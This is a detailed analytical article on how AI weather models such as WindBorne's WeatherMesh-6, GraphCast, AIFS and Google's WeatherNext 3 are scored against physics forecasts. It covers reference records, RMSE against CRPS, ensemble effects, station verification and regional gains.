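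ERA5 can also be wrong. Christensen and colleagues found that on about 7% of dates between 2014 and 2016, GraphCast's six-hour forecasts for 06:00 UTC were up to 5 °C colder than ERA5 across a region about 1,000 km wide, centred on the Ethiopian Highlands. The error was in ERA5, which had combined station readings from one time of day with a forecast for another. Scoring against ERA5 would therefore have counted GraphCast's correct forecasts as errors.

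The operational ECMWF analysis contained the same error, so switching to it would not have helped. GraphCast was trained on these faulty maps but mostly learned to ignore them, losing a little accuracy in the region. The affected area is too small to change a global score much, but similar errors can occur in a record wherever stations are sparse.

### The 4.5-day result under two yardsticks

WindBorne has not published, in degrees, the temperature errors behind its headline. A table in *ClimaX* (Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) lets readers repeat the calculation with GraphCast in place of WeatherMesh-6. It gives two sets of errors for IFS, one from a benchmark that uses ERA5 and the other apparently from the GraphCast paper, which scored IFS against IFS's own analysis.

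The last two columns below show how much later in the forecast GraphCast reaches the same error as IFS, estimated by linear interpolation between the published values.

| Lead time of IFS | IFS error against ERA5 | IFS error against own analysis | GraphCast error against ERA5 | GraphCast's gain, IFS scored on ERA5 | GraphCast's gain, IFS scored on own analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 0.97 °C | 0.35 °C | 0.50 °C | 2.9 days | none |
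| 1 day | 1.02 °C | 0.66 °C | 0.62 °C | 2.4 days | 0.25 days |
| 3 days | 1.30 °C | 1.06 °C | 0.94 °C | 1.7 days | 0.6 days |
| 5 days | 1.71 °C | 1.52 °C | 1.36 °C | 1.3 days | 0.6 days |

In the one-day row, IFS has an error of 1.02 °C against ERA5. GraphCast's error is 0.94 °C at three days and 1.36 °C at five, so it reaches 1.02 °C at about 3.4 days, a gain of 2.4 days over IFS. Against its own analysis, IFS has an error of only 0.66 °C, which GraphCast reaches at 30 hours, a gain of 6 hours. GraphCast's forecasts are the same in both calculations, so more than two days of the 2.4-day gain come from the record used to score IFS.

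The comparison with ERA5 gives odd results at short lead times, as the 6-hour row shows. GraphCast's three-day forecast has a smaller error than IFS's six-hour forecast. IFS also seems to lose almost no accuracy between six hours and one day, because most of its error was there from the start.

A simple model fits these numbers well. Suppose the error of IFS against ERA5 combines a forecast error $e$, which grows with lead time, and a fixed mismatch $d$ between the two records. If they are independent,

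$$\text{RMSE}^2 = e^2 + d^2$$

With the own-analysis error as $e$, the one-day row gives a mismatch of $d = \sqrt{1.02^2 - 0.66^2} \approx 0.78$ °C, and the other rows give between 0.75 and 0.91 °C. The mismatch stays about the same while the forecast error more than quadruples, so it dominates the one-day score but matters much less by day five. One day ahead is therefore a particularly favourable lead time for counting the days gained on IFS.

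The exact values are uncertain because Nguyen and colleagues seem to have read some of them off published graphs. The two IFS columns also come from different grids, so interpolation could account for part of the mismatch. GraphCast had a small advantage too, because it started from ERA5. At 00:00 and 12:00 UTC, ERA5 uses observations from up to nine hours after the nominal time, compared with three hours for the operational analysis. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) raised this as a problem with earlier comparisons, and *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) left IFS out of one comparison for this reason.

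Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues report that the extra observations changed GraphCast's error by up to 5%. Raising all of GraphCast's errors by 5% would cut its one-day gains to just over two days against ERA5 and about one hour against the IFS analysis. WeatherMesh-6 uses data available in real time, so it does not benefit from the extra observations.

The GraphCast figures date from about 2018, but later tests also found a large gap at one day. In the table, GraphCast's one-day error against ERA5 is 39% lower than that of IFS. Du and colleagues found a 37.7% advantage for WeatherMesh-3 on the same variable and lead time in 2024, also against ERA5. WindBorne reports a similar figure of "up to 38%" for WeatherMesh-6, but that is relative to the IFS ensemble mean, and WindBorne does not say which variable it refers to.

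Newer figures support the smaller IFS error. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (Zhdanov, Lucic and colleagues, 2026) lists one-day errors in 2-metre temperature for 2020, on a coarser 1.5-degree grid. The error is 0.54 °C for the single high-resolution IFS forecast and 0.48 °C for GraphCast, a difference of 12%. The paper does not name the record each forecast was scored against, but it follows the WeatherBench 2 method elsewhere, and an IFS error this small is consistent with scoring IFS against its own analysis.

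Their table also allows a rough estimate for WeatherMesh-6. It includes FGN, the Google DeepMind model on which WeatherNext 2 is based. WindBorne says that WeatherMesh-6 appears at least competitive with FGN in indirect comparisons. FGN's error is 0.42 °C at one day and 1.86 °C at ten days. If the error grows in a straight line between those points, FGN reaches the same error 18 hours later than the single IFS forecast and 26 hours later than the IFS ensemble mean. The 26-hour figure is probably too high, because in 2020 the ensemble ran on a coarser grid than the analysis, which raised its error from the start.

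If WeatherMesh-6 is about as accurate as FGN, scoring IFS against its own analysis would shrink WeatherMesh-6's 3.5-day gain to roughly one day. WindBorne could replace this estimate with a measured figure by publishing both sets of error curves.

### Removing the mismatch before scoring

Forecasters can correct a steady bias. If IFS is always 1 °C too cold at some location, a weather service adds a degree before publishing the forecast. Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) built a score around this idea in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. They convert each model's single-valued forecasts into the probability forecasts that would best fit what happened, requiring that a higher model value never lead to a lower forecast. They then calculate the CRPS of those probability forecasts.

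Adding a degree to every forecast leaves this score unchanged, so a constant offset between IFS and the chosen record does not count against IFS. The same correction applies to the AI models, so neither side benefits from being better tuned to the record. GraphCast still outperformed IFS on the WeatherBench 2 data, so the AI models' lead does not come only from learning ERA5's biases, though this test did not include WeatherMesh.

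However, the method leaves out errors that someone using the raw forecast would notice, and it fits the corrections to the same data it uses for scoring. It measures how useful a forecast could become after correction, so a customer who wants a temperature straight from WindBorne's data feed may care more about the uncorrected error.

### From percentages to days, and to decades

The live scoreboard's temperature comparison runs from April 2025 to July 2026, a longer period than the announcement covers. WeatherMesh-6's overall lead over the IFS ensemble mean shrinks from 23.8% at one day to 22.9% at three days, 18.2% at seven and 15.1% at ten. Its lead on 2-metre temperature is 20.0%.

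A forecast can have a large lead at one day and a smaller lead overall. In the table above, where both are scored against ERA5, GraphCast's lead over IFS falls from 39% at one day to 28% at three days and 20% at five. A fixed mismatch with the scoring record produces this pattern because it makes up a smaller share of the total error as the forecast gets worse.

A 20% lead equals about 24 hours under the conversion by Rasp, Babenko and colleagues. In *Pangu-Weather*, Bi, Xie and colleagues (2022) similarly linked RMSE reductions of more than 10% to a "forecast time gain" of 10 to 15 hours, so 20% would equate to 20 to 30 hours.

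Neither conversion works for every variable and lead time. In the GraphCast table, a 20% advantage at a lead time of five days corresponds to 1.3 days, and an advantage of about 40% at one day corresponds to 2.4 days.

WindBorne's comparison with three decades of progress is based on the 3.5-day gain, so it also depends on the choice of record. At the same pace of one day per decade, GraphCast's gain in 2022 already equaled 24 years of progress. If the IFS were scored against its own analysis, that gain would equal two and a half years. This method is a poor measure of progress because its results for the same forecasts depend so heavily on the record.

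The overall figures support a smaller claim. By Google's rough conversion, they amount to an improvement of about 18 to 29 hours, or around a decade of progress. They also use ERA5, so some of the mismatch remains in them.

### Checking against weather stations

Scoring forecasts against weather stations is one way to settle the disagreement between gridded records, and both sides favour it. Du considers direct observations better than any analysis. Rasp, Babenko and colleagues note that analyses have known biases in surface temperature, and that AI models inherit them. ECMWF also checks its forecasts against stations.

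To score a grid forecast at a station, researchers interpolate it to the station's position and usually adjust the temperature for any difference in height. Some mismatch remains, because a thermometer may sit in a cold hollow or beside a warm runway. This mismatch adds error to every grid forecast, which shrinks one forecast's percentage lead over another but not its lead in days. If two forecasts have errors of 1 and 0.8 °C, and the mismatch adds an independent error of 1.5 °C to both, the total errors become 1.80 and 1.70 °C, and the 20% lead shrinks to about 6%. The lead in days stays the same, because forecasts with equal errors before the mismatch is added still have equal errors afterward. A station test reported in days would therefore be the best check on WindBorne's headline claim.

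*A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2024) compared IFS with GraphCast and the paper's own model, Aurora, at stations around the world in 2022. For temperature, IFS was ahead only during the first 12 hours. In the GraphCast table, the AI model is already far ahead at six hours when both models are scored against ERA5, but it takes the lead at about 20 hours when IFS is scored against its own analysis. The station result falls between the two and is closer to the second. It confirms that the AI models were better from half a day onward, but doesn't support a gap of several days at the start.

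The WeatherNext 3 paper has the most detailed recent station results. Google trained the model on readings from about 5,000 airport stations and 15,000 stations in regional networks, but withheld a random 5% of the stations for testing. The model has a separate output for stations that accounts for local features such as elevation. At withheld airport stations in 2024, this output's CRPS for 2-metre temperature was up to 40% lower than the IFS ensemble's at short lead times, and up to 30% lower than WeatherNext 2's. The output was only a few percent more accurate at stations used in training, so what the model learned also applies to new places.

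That 40% is close to WindBorne's 38%, but it comes largely from learning to correct for local conditions. WeatherNext 2 learned only from gridded analyses, so it is more comparable to WeatherMesh-6. If both maximum gains occurred at the same lead time, WeatherNext 2's error was about 14% lower than the IFS ensemble's (0.60 / 0.70 = 0.86). In the summer of 2026, the new version of AIFS was about as accurate as WeatherNext 2 for temperature at these stations. The leading AI models may therefore differ less in accuracy at weather stations than a 32% gap on ERA5 suggests, though WindBorne tested the older AIFS.

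WindBorne says on its scoreboard that internal checks against weather stations and its own balloons are consistent with the ERA5 results, but it gives no numbers for the global WeatherMesh-6 model. "Consistent" could mean that WeatherMesh-6 also leads at stations, which is likely, or that it leads by as much as it does against ERA5, which would be more surprising. The company could be more specific. In June 2025 it was already tracking errors at more than 4,000 airport stations on a dashboard it planned to make public, and it has published a station comparison for its separate 3-kilometre model over the United States.

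Scores against ERA5 and scores against weather stations are also less independent than they look. ERA5 uses station readings to correct its 2-metre temperatures, so a neural network that imitates ERA5 well should do fairly well near stations. ERA5 can differ most from the true weather in places without stations, and station scores can't measure those errors.

Google ran into this problem while training WeatherNext 3. The model's station output had strong biases in the Andes, the Himalayas and some high-latitude oceans, where it had few readings to learn from. The researchers added 2,000 artificial stations an hour at random locations, with values from ERA5 or recent IFS data. This greatly reduced the biases without worsening scores at withheld stations. Without gridded data like these, the researchers would have had little to correct the biases with.

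## Choosing the score and the rival forecast

WindBorne's headline percentages also depend on the score and rival forecasts it used. It compared the RMSE of ensemble means, which favours smooth forecasts. The rival forecasts came from versions of IFS and AIFS that ECMWF replaced in May 2026, and Google has since released a strong new competitor.

### Why a blurred forecast scores well

RMSE squares every error, so a forecast that puts a sharp feature slightly in the wrong place scores badly. Du illustrates this with a storm that drops 2 mm of rain over a circular area. A forecast that places the storm a little too far left or right has a mean squared error of 0.498, while one that averages those two positions, with 1 mm of rain over a larger area, has an error of 0.249.

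The numbers fit a misplaced storm that overlaps about half of the real one. That forecast is wrong by 2 mm over the half it misses and over an equal area where no rain falls. The blurred forecast is wrong over twice as much ground, but only by 1 mm, and squaring makes the smaller errors count for much less. A forecast of no rain would also score about 0.498, even though the misplaced forecast had the right storm in nearly the right place.

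The same thing happens at a single point. Suppose a town has an even chance of 2 mm of rain or none. A forecast of 2 mm has a squared error of either 0 or 4, which averages 2, and so does a forecast of no rain. A forecast of 1 mm always has a squared error of 1. In general, if the possible outcomes have mean $m$ and variance $s^2$, a forecast $f$ has an expected squared error of

$$(f-m)^2+s^2$$

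The expected squared error is smallest when the forecast $f$ equals the mean of the possible outcomes, so a network trained to minimize it learns to predict that mean. The possible outcomes spread out as lead time grows, which makes the network's maps smoother.

### Two views of blur

WindBorne chose the ECMWF ensemble mean as its benchmark because a network trained on squared error produces something close to the average outcome in one pass. A physics model needs many runs to estimate that average. Averaging blurs the forecast, and critics have long called blur the main limitation of AI models that produce a single forecast. WindBorne's team used to agree, but Du now argues that it is a feature. She points out that nobody faults an ensemble mean for being smooth, so people should judge these networks as ensemble means too.

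ECMWF treats blur more as a defect. In May 2026 it introduced a version of its single-forecast model, AIFS Single, that produces less smooth forecasts but has a slightly higher RMSE. *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the new forecasts as more useful despite the higher RMSE. The new version also has a more realistic pattern of rising and sinking air in the tropics. *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports that such improvements did not lead directly to better scores.

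Du is right that the average is a legitimate forecast, and it suits someone who needs the expected temperature over a large region. But averaging blurs the map and leaves out the uncertainty. A forecast of 1 mm could mean steady drizzle everywhere or an even chance of 2 mm or none, and someone worried about flooding needs to know which. An ensemble can distinguish the two cases because its members would be similar in the first and differ in the second.

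### Comparing single forecasts with ensemble means

Averaging lowers RMSE so much that a comparison between a single forecast and an ensemble mean can be badly misleading. Suppose an ensemble is well calibrated, meaning that the real weather behaves like one more member drawn from the same range of outcomes. The mean of $M$ members then has an expected squared error of

$$s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right)$$

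The first part, $s^2$, is the unavoidable uncertainty in the weather. The second part is the error from estimating the average from a limited number of members. The total is $2s^2$ for one member and close to $s^2$ for a very large ensemble, so a single member's RMSE is up to $\sqrt{2}$ (about 1.41) times that of the ensemble mean.

The ratio is smaller for ECMWF's control forecast because its starting state is unaltered. In the first days its error is close to that of the ensemble mean, and the gap widens as the forecast loses accuracy. WeatherMesh-6 has no such control, so if its ensemble is well calibrated, its "deterministic" forecast should have nearly the full 41% disadvantage from the start.

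The difference between an ensemble mean and a single member is enough to reverse the ranking. On WindBorne's scoreboard, WeatherMesh-6's ensemble mean leads the IFS ensemble mean by 15.1% overall at ten days, but a single WeatherMesh-6 member would have an RMSE about 20% higher than the IFS ensemble mean (0.849 × 1.41 = 1.20). If two systems were equally good, comparing the ensemble mean of one with a single member of the other would show the ensemble mean leading by up to 29%.

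WindBorne's headline comparison avoids this problem by using ensemble means for all three systems, but the problem does affect its comparison of WeatherMesh-4 with WeatherMesh-3. Averaging could explain much of that 42.4% gain, though probably not the full 29%, because WeatherMesh-3's forecasts were already somewhat blurred. Another chart in WindBorne's announcement compares the WeatherMesh-6 ensemble mean with single forecasts from other models, as the caption states.

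Both sides of the headline comparison are ensemble means, but WeatherMesh-6 has 128 members and the ECMWF ensembles have 51. The effect on RMSE is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+1/128}{1+1/51}}\approx 0.994$$

The extra members lower the error by about 0.6%. Even an unlimited number would lower it by only 1% compared with 51 members. Ensemble size therefore explains almost none of WindBorne's leads of up to 38% over IFS and 32% over AIFS.

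### Scoring the whole ensemble with CRPS

The RMSE of an ensemble mean ignores how far apart the members are. Three members that forecast 12, 16 and 17 °C have the same mean as three that all forecast 15 °C, so both ensembles get the same RMSE. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) also takes the spread into account. For members $x_1,\dots,x_M$ and an observed value $y$, it is

$$\text{CRPS}=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i}|x_i-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|x_i-x_j|$$

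The first term is the members' average miss. The second subtracts half the average difference between members, which rewards the ensemble for representing uncertainty. A wider spread increases this reward but usually also increases the average miss, so over many forecasts an ensemble scores best when its spread matches the real uncertainty. For a forecast with only one member, CRPS is the size of the miss.

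If the thermometer shows 14 °C, the members at 12, 16 and 17 °C miss by an average of 2.33 degrees. The formula also compares each member with all three, including itself, which gives nine pairings with an average difference of 2.22 degrees. Subtracting half of that from 2.33 gives a CRPS of 1.22 °C. Three members at 15 °C would score 1.00 °C, which is better.

The first ensemble does worse partly because it is small. Pairing a member with itself always gives a difference of zero, and with three members, a third of the pairings are of this kind. "Fair" CRPS leaves them out. The average difference then rises to 3.33 °C, half of which is 1.67 °C, so the score falls to 0.67 °C. The ensemble at 15 °C still scores 1.00 °C. Averaged over many forecasts, fair CRPS estimates what the same model would score with an unlimited number of members.

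The table shows how much a limited number of members raises each score for a well-calibrated ensemble.

| Members | Example | Increase in RMSE of the mean | Increase in plain CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single member | 41% | 100% |
| 51 | IFS and AIFS | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 64 | WeatherNext 3 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 128 | WeatherMesh-6 | 0.4% | 0.8% |

Having 128 members instead of 51 thus lowers plain CRPS by about 1.2%, twice the effect on RMSE but still small.

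WindBorne reports that WeatherMesh-6 had a lower plain CRPS than AIFS in July 2025 for key surface and upper-air variables at every lead time out to 15 days. It also did better on fair CRPS, so the larger ensemble does not explain the result. WindBorne published the plain version because customers receive the information from all 128 members. Rasp and colleagues prefer plain CRPS for WeatherNext 3 for a similar reason.

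This result shows that WeatherMesh-6's advantage extends beyond its average forecast. But WindBorne calls the evaluation preliminary, and it covers only one month, which was in the northern summer and was the AIFS ensemble's first in operation. WindBorne's RMSE comparison covers nine months.

Researchers usually calculate CRPS separately at each point and time, so it doesn't measure whether an individual ensemble member forms a plausible weather map. WeatherNext 3, which Google trained mainly on point-by-point CRPS, scores very well, but some members' rainfall maps show faint hexagonal patterns. In its output for weather stations, a single member can be too warm or too cold across the whole globe, and the bias changes every six hours.

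One remedy is to compare average or maximum values over regions. Rasp and colleagues did this for rainfall and found no systematic loss of accuracy over larger areas. WindBorne describes its ensemble members as realistic and physically coherent, but its RMSE and CRPS results cannot confirm that. A wind-farm operator who wants to know whether several sites could lose wind at the same time would need this kind of test.

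### ECMWF's new forecasting systems

ECMWF's upgrade of 12 May 2026 changed both of WindBorne's rivals. The new physics model, IFS Cycle 50r1, has a new ocean and sea-ice model, and its data assimilation treats the atmosphere, ocean and sea ice as one connected system. ECMWF also changed how the model represents heavy showers, which had tended to stay in one place for too long. It stopped issuing a separate high-resolution forecast because that had become a duplicate of the ensemble's control forecast.

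AIFS v2 adds forecasts of ocean waves and snow cover, and data from higher in the stratosphere. ECMWF also changed the score used to train the ensemble so that it covers several spatial scales, which reduces artificial patterns in the forecasts.

ECMWF had to replace IFS and AIFS together because AIFS starts from the IFS analysis. *ECMWF Updates*, a presentation by Mike Sleigh and colleagues, describes the new analysis as more accurate than the old one. But Clare and colleagues report that starting the old AIFS from the new analysis made its forecasts significantly worse, increasing errors in 2-metre temperature by up to 20%.

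A more accurate starting analysis can make a neural network's forecast worse, because the network has learned from the old analysis, including its errors. Suppose the old analysis always made the air over Arctic sea ice 2 °C too warm. Given the correct temperature on an ordinary day, a network trained on that analysis would forecast what usually follows a cold spell. A physics model is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses the same equations whatever the starting state.

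To fix this, ECMWF continued training AIFS with about five months of experimental data from the new system. Chantry and colleagues first used only the new data in the last stage of training. The network either adapted too closely to that small sample or failed to learn enough, depending on how fast they let it change. Mixing the new data with older operational analyses worked better.

December was the only winter month in the experimental data, and performance remained weak in the Arctic. From January to March 2026, the new AIFS Single's errors in 2-metre temperature there were up to 30% higher than the old version's, with each version scored against its own starting analysis. The AIFS ensemble was also weakest in the Arctic, but when scored against direct observations, its temperature forecasts there were still generally better than those of the new IFS.

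WindBorne's lead over AIFS in 2-metre temperature, the headline variable, may not have changed much, since the upgrade improved AIFS least on that variable. Its lead in the stratosphere is more likely to have shrunk, because the single-forecast version of AIFS improved by about three days of lead time at 50 and 100 hPa (roughly 20 and 16 km up).

The upgrade could also have affected WeatherMesh-6, which takes an ECMWF analysis as its first background. WindBorne's assimilation network corrects that background with observations before the forecast begins, which may limit any harm. The company's announcement does not discuss the upgrade. WindBorne's scoreboard runs to July 2026 and mixes the old and new versions, so a fresh comparison would need to begin after 12 May.

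ECMWF also ended its daily runs of four outside AI models that month: Aurora, FourCastNet, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. WeatherMesh was not among them, but if ECMWF had run it daily, outsiders could have easily compared it with its rivals.

Sleigh listed AIFS v3 for the last quarter of 2026, with details still to be settled, but ECMWF had not announced its launch by 4 December. Chantry and colleagues expect version 3 to benefit from more data from the new IFS, covering more of the year.

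### WeatherNext 3

Google's WeatherNext 3, released in September 2026, is a newer rival to AIFS and WeatherMesh-6. It produces a 64-member forecast every hour, and its surface maps have a grid spacing of 0.1 degrees (about 11 km), compared with 25 km for WeatherMesh-6.

Its lead of about 10% over the new AIFS ensemble, on upper-air variables in the first week of the forecast, comes from at most 84 start times, at 00:00 and 12:00 UTC between 1 July and 11 August 2026. Rasp and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences. They used the version of WeatherNext 3 that Google runs every day. Its training data ran to 30 June and included several months from the new IFS.

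It is tempting to set this 10% beside WindBorne's 32% and conclude that WeatherMesh-6 is better. The two figures measure different things.

| | WindBorne's result | Google's result |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over AIFS | up to 32% | about 10% |
| Version of AIFS | 1 | 2 |
| Score | RMSE of the ensemble mean | CRPS of the whole ensemble |
| What the figure summarizes | largest lead for any variable and lead time | average over upper-air variables in the first week |
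| Period | July 2025 to March 2026 | 1 July to 11 August 2026 |
| Record of the true weather | almost certainly ERA5 | ECMWF starting states |

Comparing a maximum with an average is enough by itself to make the ranking meaningless, because a model that leads by 10% on average could easily lead by 30% on its best variable. The choice of record adds to the problem, especially near the surface.

Google's previous model, WeatherNext 2, allows a rough comparison of WeatherNext 3 and WeatherMesh-6. WindBorne considers WeatherMesh-6 at least competitive with FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, though it lacked the data for a direct comparison. WeatherNext 3 is about 5% better than WeatherNext 2 on upper-air variables. This suggests that WeatherNext 3 and WeatherMesh-6 are close, with Google perhaps slightly ahead on those variables. The order is uncertain because a gap of a few percent could disappear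 or reverse with a different score or record.

WindBorne called WeatherMesh-6 the most skilful medium-range model to date in June, and Google claimed a new state of the art in September. Google's researchers cite WindBorne's announcement as an example of work on AI data assimilation, but they did not test WeatherMesh-6. In November the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, described plans to assess Google's WeatherNext 3 under a multi-year agreement with the company. Its *Exploring future forecasting* says scientists will do this in experimental settings, separate from the Met Office's operational forecasts.

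### Two kinds of hourly forecast

Both companies present hourly forecasts as an advance on the usual six-hour cycle, and WindBorne announced its forecasts three months before Google. WindBorne reruns its data assimilation each hour with whatever new observations have arrived. Google instead gives its forecasting network the latest available ECMWF analysis, or a short ECMWF forecast started from it, along with hourly images from geostationary satellites, which stay above the same part of the Earth.

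The companies also count lead time differently. WindBorne keeps the starting time fixed for six hours and adds newer observations to later runs. Google moves the starting time forward every hour, but each forecast comes out about seven hours after its starting time.

Rasp and colleagues give the example of someone making a decision at 16:00 UTC. The newest WeatherNext 3 forecast starts at 09:00. It uses a three-hour ECMWF forecast from 06:00 and satellite images from 09:00 to 14:00. Its prediction for 18:00 counts as a nine-hour forecast, although 18:00 is two hours away for the user. If the model ran only every six hours, the newest forecast would start at 06:00 and the same prediction would count as a 12-hour forecast.

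A WeatherMesh-6 forecast labelled "24 hours ahead" can therefore reach its user more than 23 hours before the weather it predicts, while a WeatherNext 3 forecast with the same label arrives about 17 hours before. Comparing the two by label would ignore a difference that matters a great deal when planning the next day.

### Scoring forecasts by delivery time

One way to account for these delays is to choose a moment, take the newest forecast each system has delivered by then, and score them on the same future weather. The scores then reflect processing time and update frequency as well as each model's accuracy.

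Rasp and colleagues used this approach to measure the value of hourly updates for rainfall. They compared WeatherNext 3 with an otherwise identical system that ran every six hours. The hourly forecasts gained two to three hours of lead time, about as much as expected from their fresher data. The improvement was greatest in the first hours of the forecast, when a new storm can quickly make an older forecast obsolete.

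Delivery-time scoring would help WindBorne against AIFS. On ECMWF's schedule, the 00:00 AIFS forecast is available from 06:40, later than the 05:00 to 06:00 that WindBorne gives, and the next one arrives six hours afterwards. The newest AIFS forecast is therefore always between 6 hours 40 minutes and 12 hours 40 minutes old. If its analysis includes observations up to three hours after the starting time, its newest data are between 3 hours 40 minutes and 9 hours 40 minutes old.

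WeatherMesh-6 starts a run every hour and delivers it within about 40 minutes, so its newest observations are between 40 minutes and 1 hour 40 minutes old. On average, they are about five and a half hours newer than the ones AIFS uses. By Google's rough conversion, that difference would reduce forecast error by 4 to 5%.

WindBorne's test of its hourly wind forecasts partly covers this, because the 05:00 run, which beat AIFS by 11.4%, became available at around the same time as AIFS. By 06:40 WindBorne would usually have a newer run, from 06:00, so its lead when AIFS arrives could be slightly larger. The announcement does not say which hourly run produced the 38% and 32% headline figures.

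Comparing forecasts available at the same time is fairer for users, because they can only act on forecasts they have. But this comparison mixes a network's skill with how recent its observations are. Researchers who want to know which network predicts the atmosphere more accurately would do better to give both networks equally recent observations, ideally the same starting state.

### WeatherMesh-4 on a public benchmark

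WindBorne has also entered WeatherMesh-4, but not WeatherMesh-6, in public comparisons. Du reports that WeatherMesh-4 ranked first among the 16 models shown on WeatherBench 2 for forecasts of 2020.

WeatherMesh-4's single forecast beat the ECMWF ensemble mean on all 1,140 combinations of variable, height and lead time that WindBorne tested, out to 15 days. It beat the ensemble mean of GenCast, Google DeepMind's ensemble model, on 67.4% of the 570 combinations the two models had in common. If a network trained on squared error behaves like an ensemble mean, as Du argues, comparing WeatherMesh-4's single forecast with an ensemble mean is reasonably fair.

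Such a count does not show the size of the wins, since a lead of 0.1% counts as much as one of 10%. The combinations are also closely related, so a model that predicts temperature well at 5 km after four days will probably do so at 6 km after four and a half days too. Still, a public ranking that tests models on the same year is better evidence than a private scorecard, and it supports WindBorne's claim to have been among the leaders a year before WeatherMesh-6.

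### The AI Weather Quest

ECMWF's AI Weather Quest is a stricter test in one respect, because teams must submit their forecasts before the weather happens. It covers a much longer range than the WeatherMesh-6 announcement. Each week, teams forecast temperature, pressure and rainfall for days 19 to 25 and days 26 to 32. In the first six months, 42 teams submitted at least one forecast (Talib, Loegel and colleagues, 2026, *The AI Weather Quest*).

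Teams divide the range of normal weather into five equally likely bands and give a probability for each. The scoring compares these probabilities with climatology, a forecast that gives every band 20%. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than climatology scores 0. Suppose a team gives the warmest band 40% and the others 15% each. If the week falls in the warmest band, the forecast scores about 0.44. If it falls in the coldest, the score is about −0.40, so misplaced confidence can leave a team below climatology.

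Beating climatology this far ahead is difficult. Only seven teams did so in the winter of 2025–26, and ECMWF's *DJF Period evaluation completed* does not list WindBorne among them. WindBorne is also not among the three top scorers of spring 2026 named in ECMWF's *Awards Webinars*. The competition's page for WindBorne shows that it took part in at least one 13-week period but gives no rank.

This is weak evidence about WeatherMesh-6. WindBorne told ECMWF that it had trained its entry for shorter lead times and run it out to 32 days, well beyond the range where it expected the model to perform well. The entry started directly from an ECMWF analysis, without WindBorne's own data assimilation, so it had no additional balloon data. WindBorne also listed the calibration of the ensemble's spread as something to improve, and spread strongly affects the scores of probability forecasts, which the contest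 judged.

The Quest shows that AI's advantage over physics models narrows at longer range. In the first two periods, the best AI-only entry had few significant advantages over IFS, except for rainfall. The overall winner, MicroDuet, which used AI to correct IFS forecasts, beat IFS significantly on all three variables.

Success in the first two weeks did not carry over to this longer range until ECMWF built a separate model for it. The model is based on the design of the AIFS ensemble but forecasts in one-day steps to limit the build-up of errors. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the model matches the physics ensemble from the second week to the sixth.

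### MetaMesh, a blend with and without WeatherMesh

WindBorne's *Introducing MetaMesh* (2026) offers users some evidence of how much WeatherMesh adds to the forecasts already available from public agencies. MetaMesh combines WeatherMesh with forecasts from IFS, AIFS and two US physics models, and gives each a weight that depends on the place, variable and lead time. WindBorne trains it on six months of past forecasts and updates the weights daily.

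WindBorne ran the version tuned to 5,349 US weather stations with and without WeatherMesh. Adding WeatherMesh lowered the RMSE for 2-metre temperature by about 6% on average and 14% two days ahead. It lowered the error by 4% for dewpoint, a measure of humidity, and by 2 to 3% for pressure and wind speed.

These gains are much smaller than the headline leads over ECMWF, but they measure how much WeatherMesh improves a blend that already included several good forecasts, with weights WindBorne had adjusted for each station. An extra 6% is valuable there, and because it was measured against thermometers, it doesn't depend on any gridded analysis.

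A model can improve a blend without being the most accurate one in it. Suppose two forecasts each have a typical error of 1 °C, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. Their average has a typical error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+0.8}{2}}\approx 0.95\ \text{°C}$$

That is a 5% improvement from combining two equally good forecasts. WeatherMesh's contribution to MetaMesh could come from being more accurate than the other models, from making different mistakes, or both.

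WindBorne attributes the whole gain to its balloons, which numbered about 300 at the time. The experiment does not support that, because removing WeatherMesh from the blend also removes its neural network, satellite data and hourly updates. In the blizzard experiment, which removed only the balloon data, the average forecast changed little. In the post that credits the balloons, WindBorne also says that WeatherMesh does not depend on ECMWF or NOAA for its starting conditions, but its own scientists describe an ECMWF analysis as the first background in WeatherMesh-6.

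The test predates WeatherMesh-6, and WindBorne does not say which versions of WeatherMesh it included. For 2-metre temperature forecasts one to three days ahead, the full blend's error was 15 to 20% lower than the best single model's. Much of that gain probably comes from combining forecasts and adjusting them to individual stations, since WeatherMesh's average contribution was 6%. A company that already receives several public forecasts could therefore improve its results considerably by blending them, before deciding whether to pay for WeatherMesh.

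## Checking regions, extremes and local weather

Most customers need forecasts for a few places and a few kinds of weather, but WindBorne's headline scores are averages over the globe and nine months. A global average can improve even if forecasts get worse for half the planet.

Suppose the globe consists of two regions of equal area. In the first, a continent with changeable weather, a new model cuts the typical temperature error from 3.0 to 2.4 °C. In the second, in the tropics, the error rises from 1.0 to 1.3 °C. The global RMSE falls from

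$$\sqrt{\frac{3.0^2+1.0^2}{2}}\approx 2.24\ \text{°C}\quad\text{to}\quad\sqrt{\frac{2.4^2+1.3^2}{2}}\approx 1.93\ \text{°C}$$

That is a 14% improvement, even though forecasts for half the globe are now 30% worse. RMSE squares errors, so the region with the larger errors dominates the score. A global score also gives a square kilometre of empty ocean the same weight as a square kilometre of Tokyo.

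### Uneven gains across the map

ECMWF has checked its own AI model, AIFS, for this problem. In *Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?*, Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti (2025) compared the single-forecast version of AIFS with the IFS control forecast for 2-metre temperature in summer 2025. They calculated each model's RMSE at every grid point and counted the points where AIFS had the lower error.

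In the northern mid-latitudes, AIFS was better than IFS at roughly 60 to 80% of points, depending on the lead time and the type of area. IFS was better at the rest, even though AIFS had the lower average error at every lead time. In the south, AIFS was better at about 50 to 90% of points.

Ben Bouallègue and colleagues repeated the count for land, for ground below 500 metres, for richer areas and for cities. In the north, AIFS did better relative to IFS over low ground. This may be because weather stations are denser there, which improves the analysis, or because the AIFS grid is too coarse for mountains. In the south, AIFS did worse relative to IFS over land at the shorter lead times. The results for cities and richer areas were weaker and mostly followed those for land in general.

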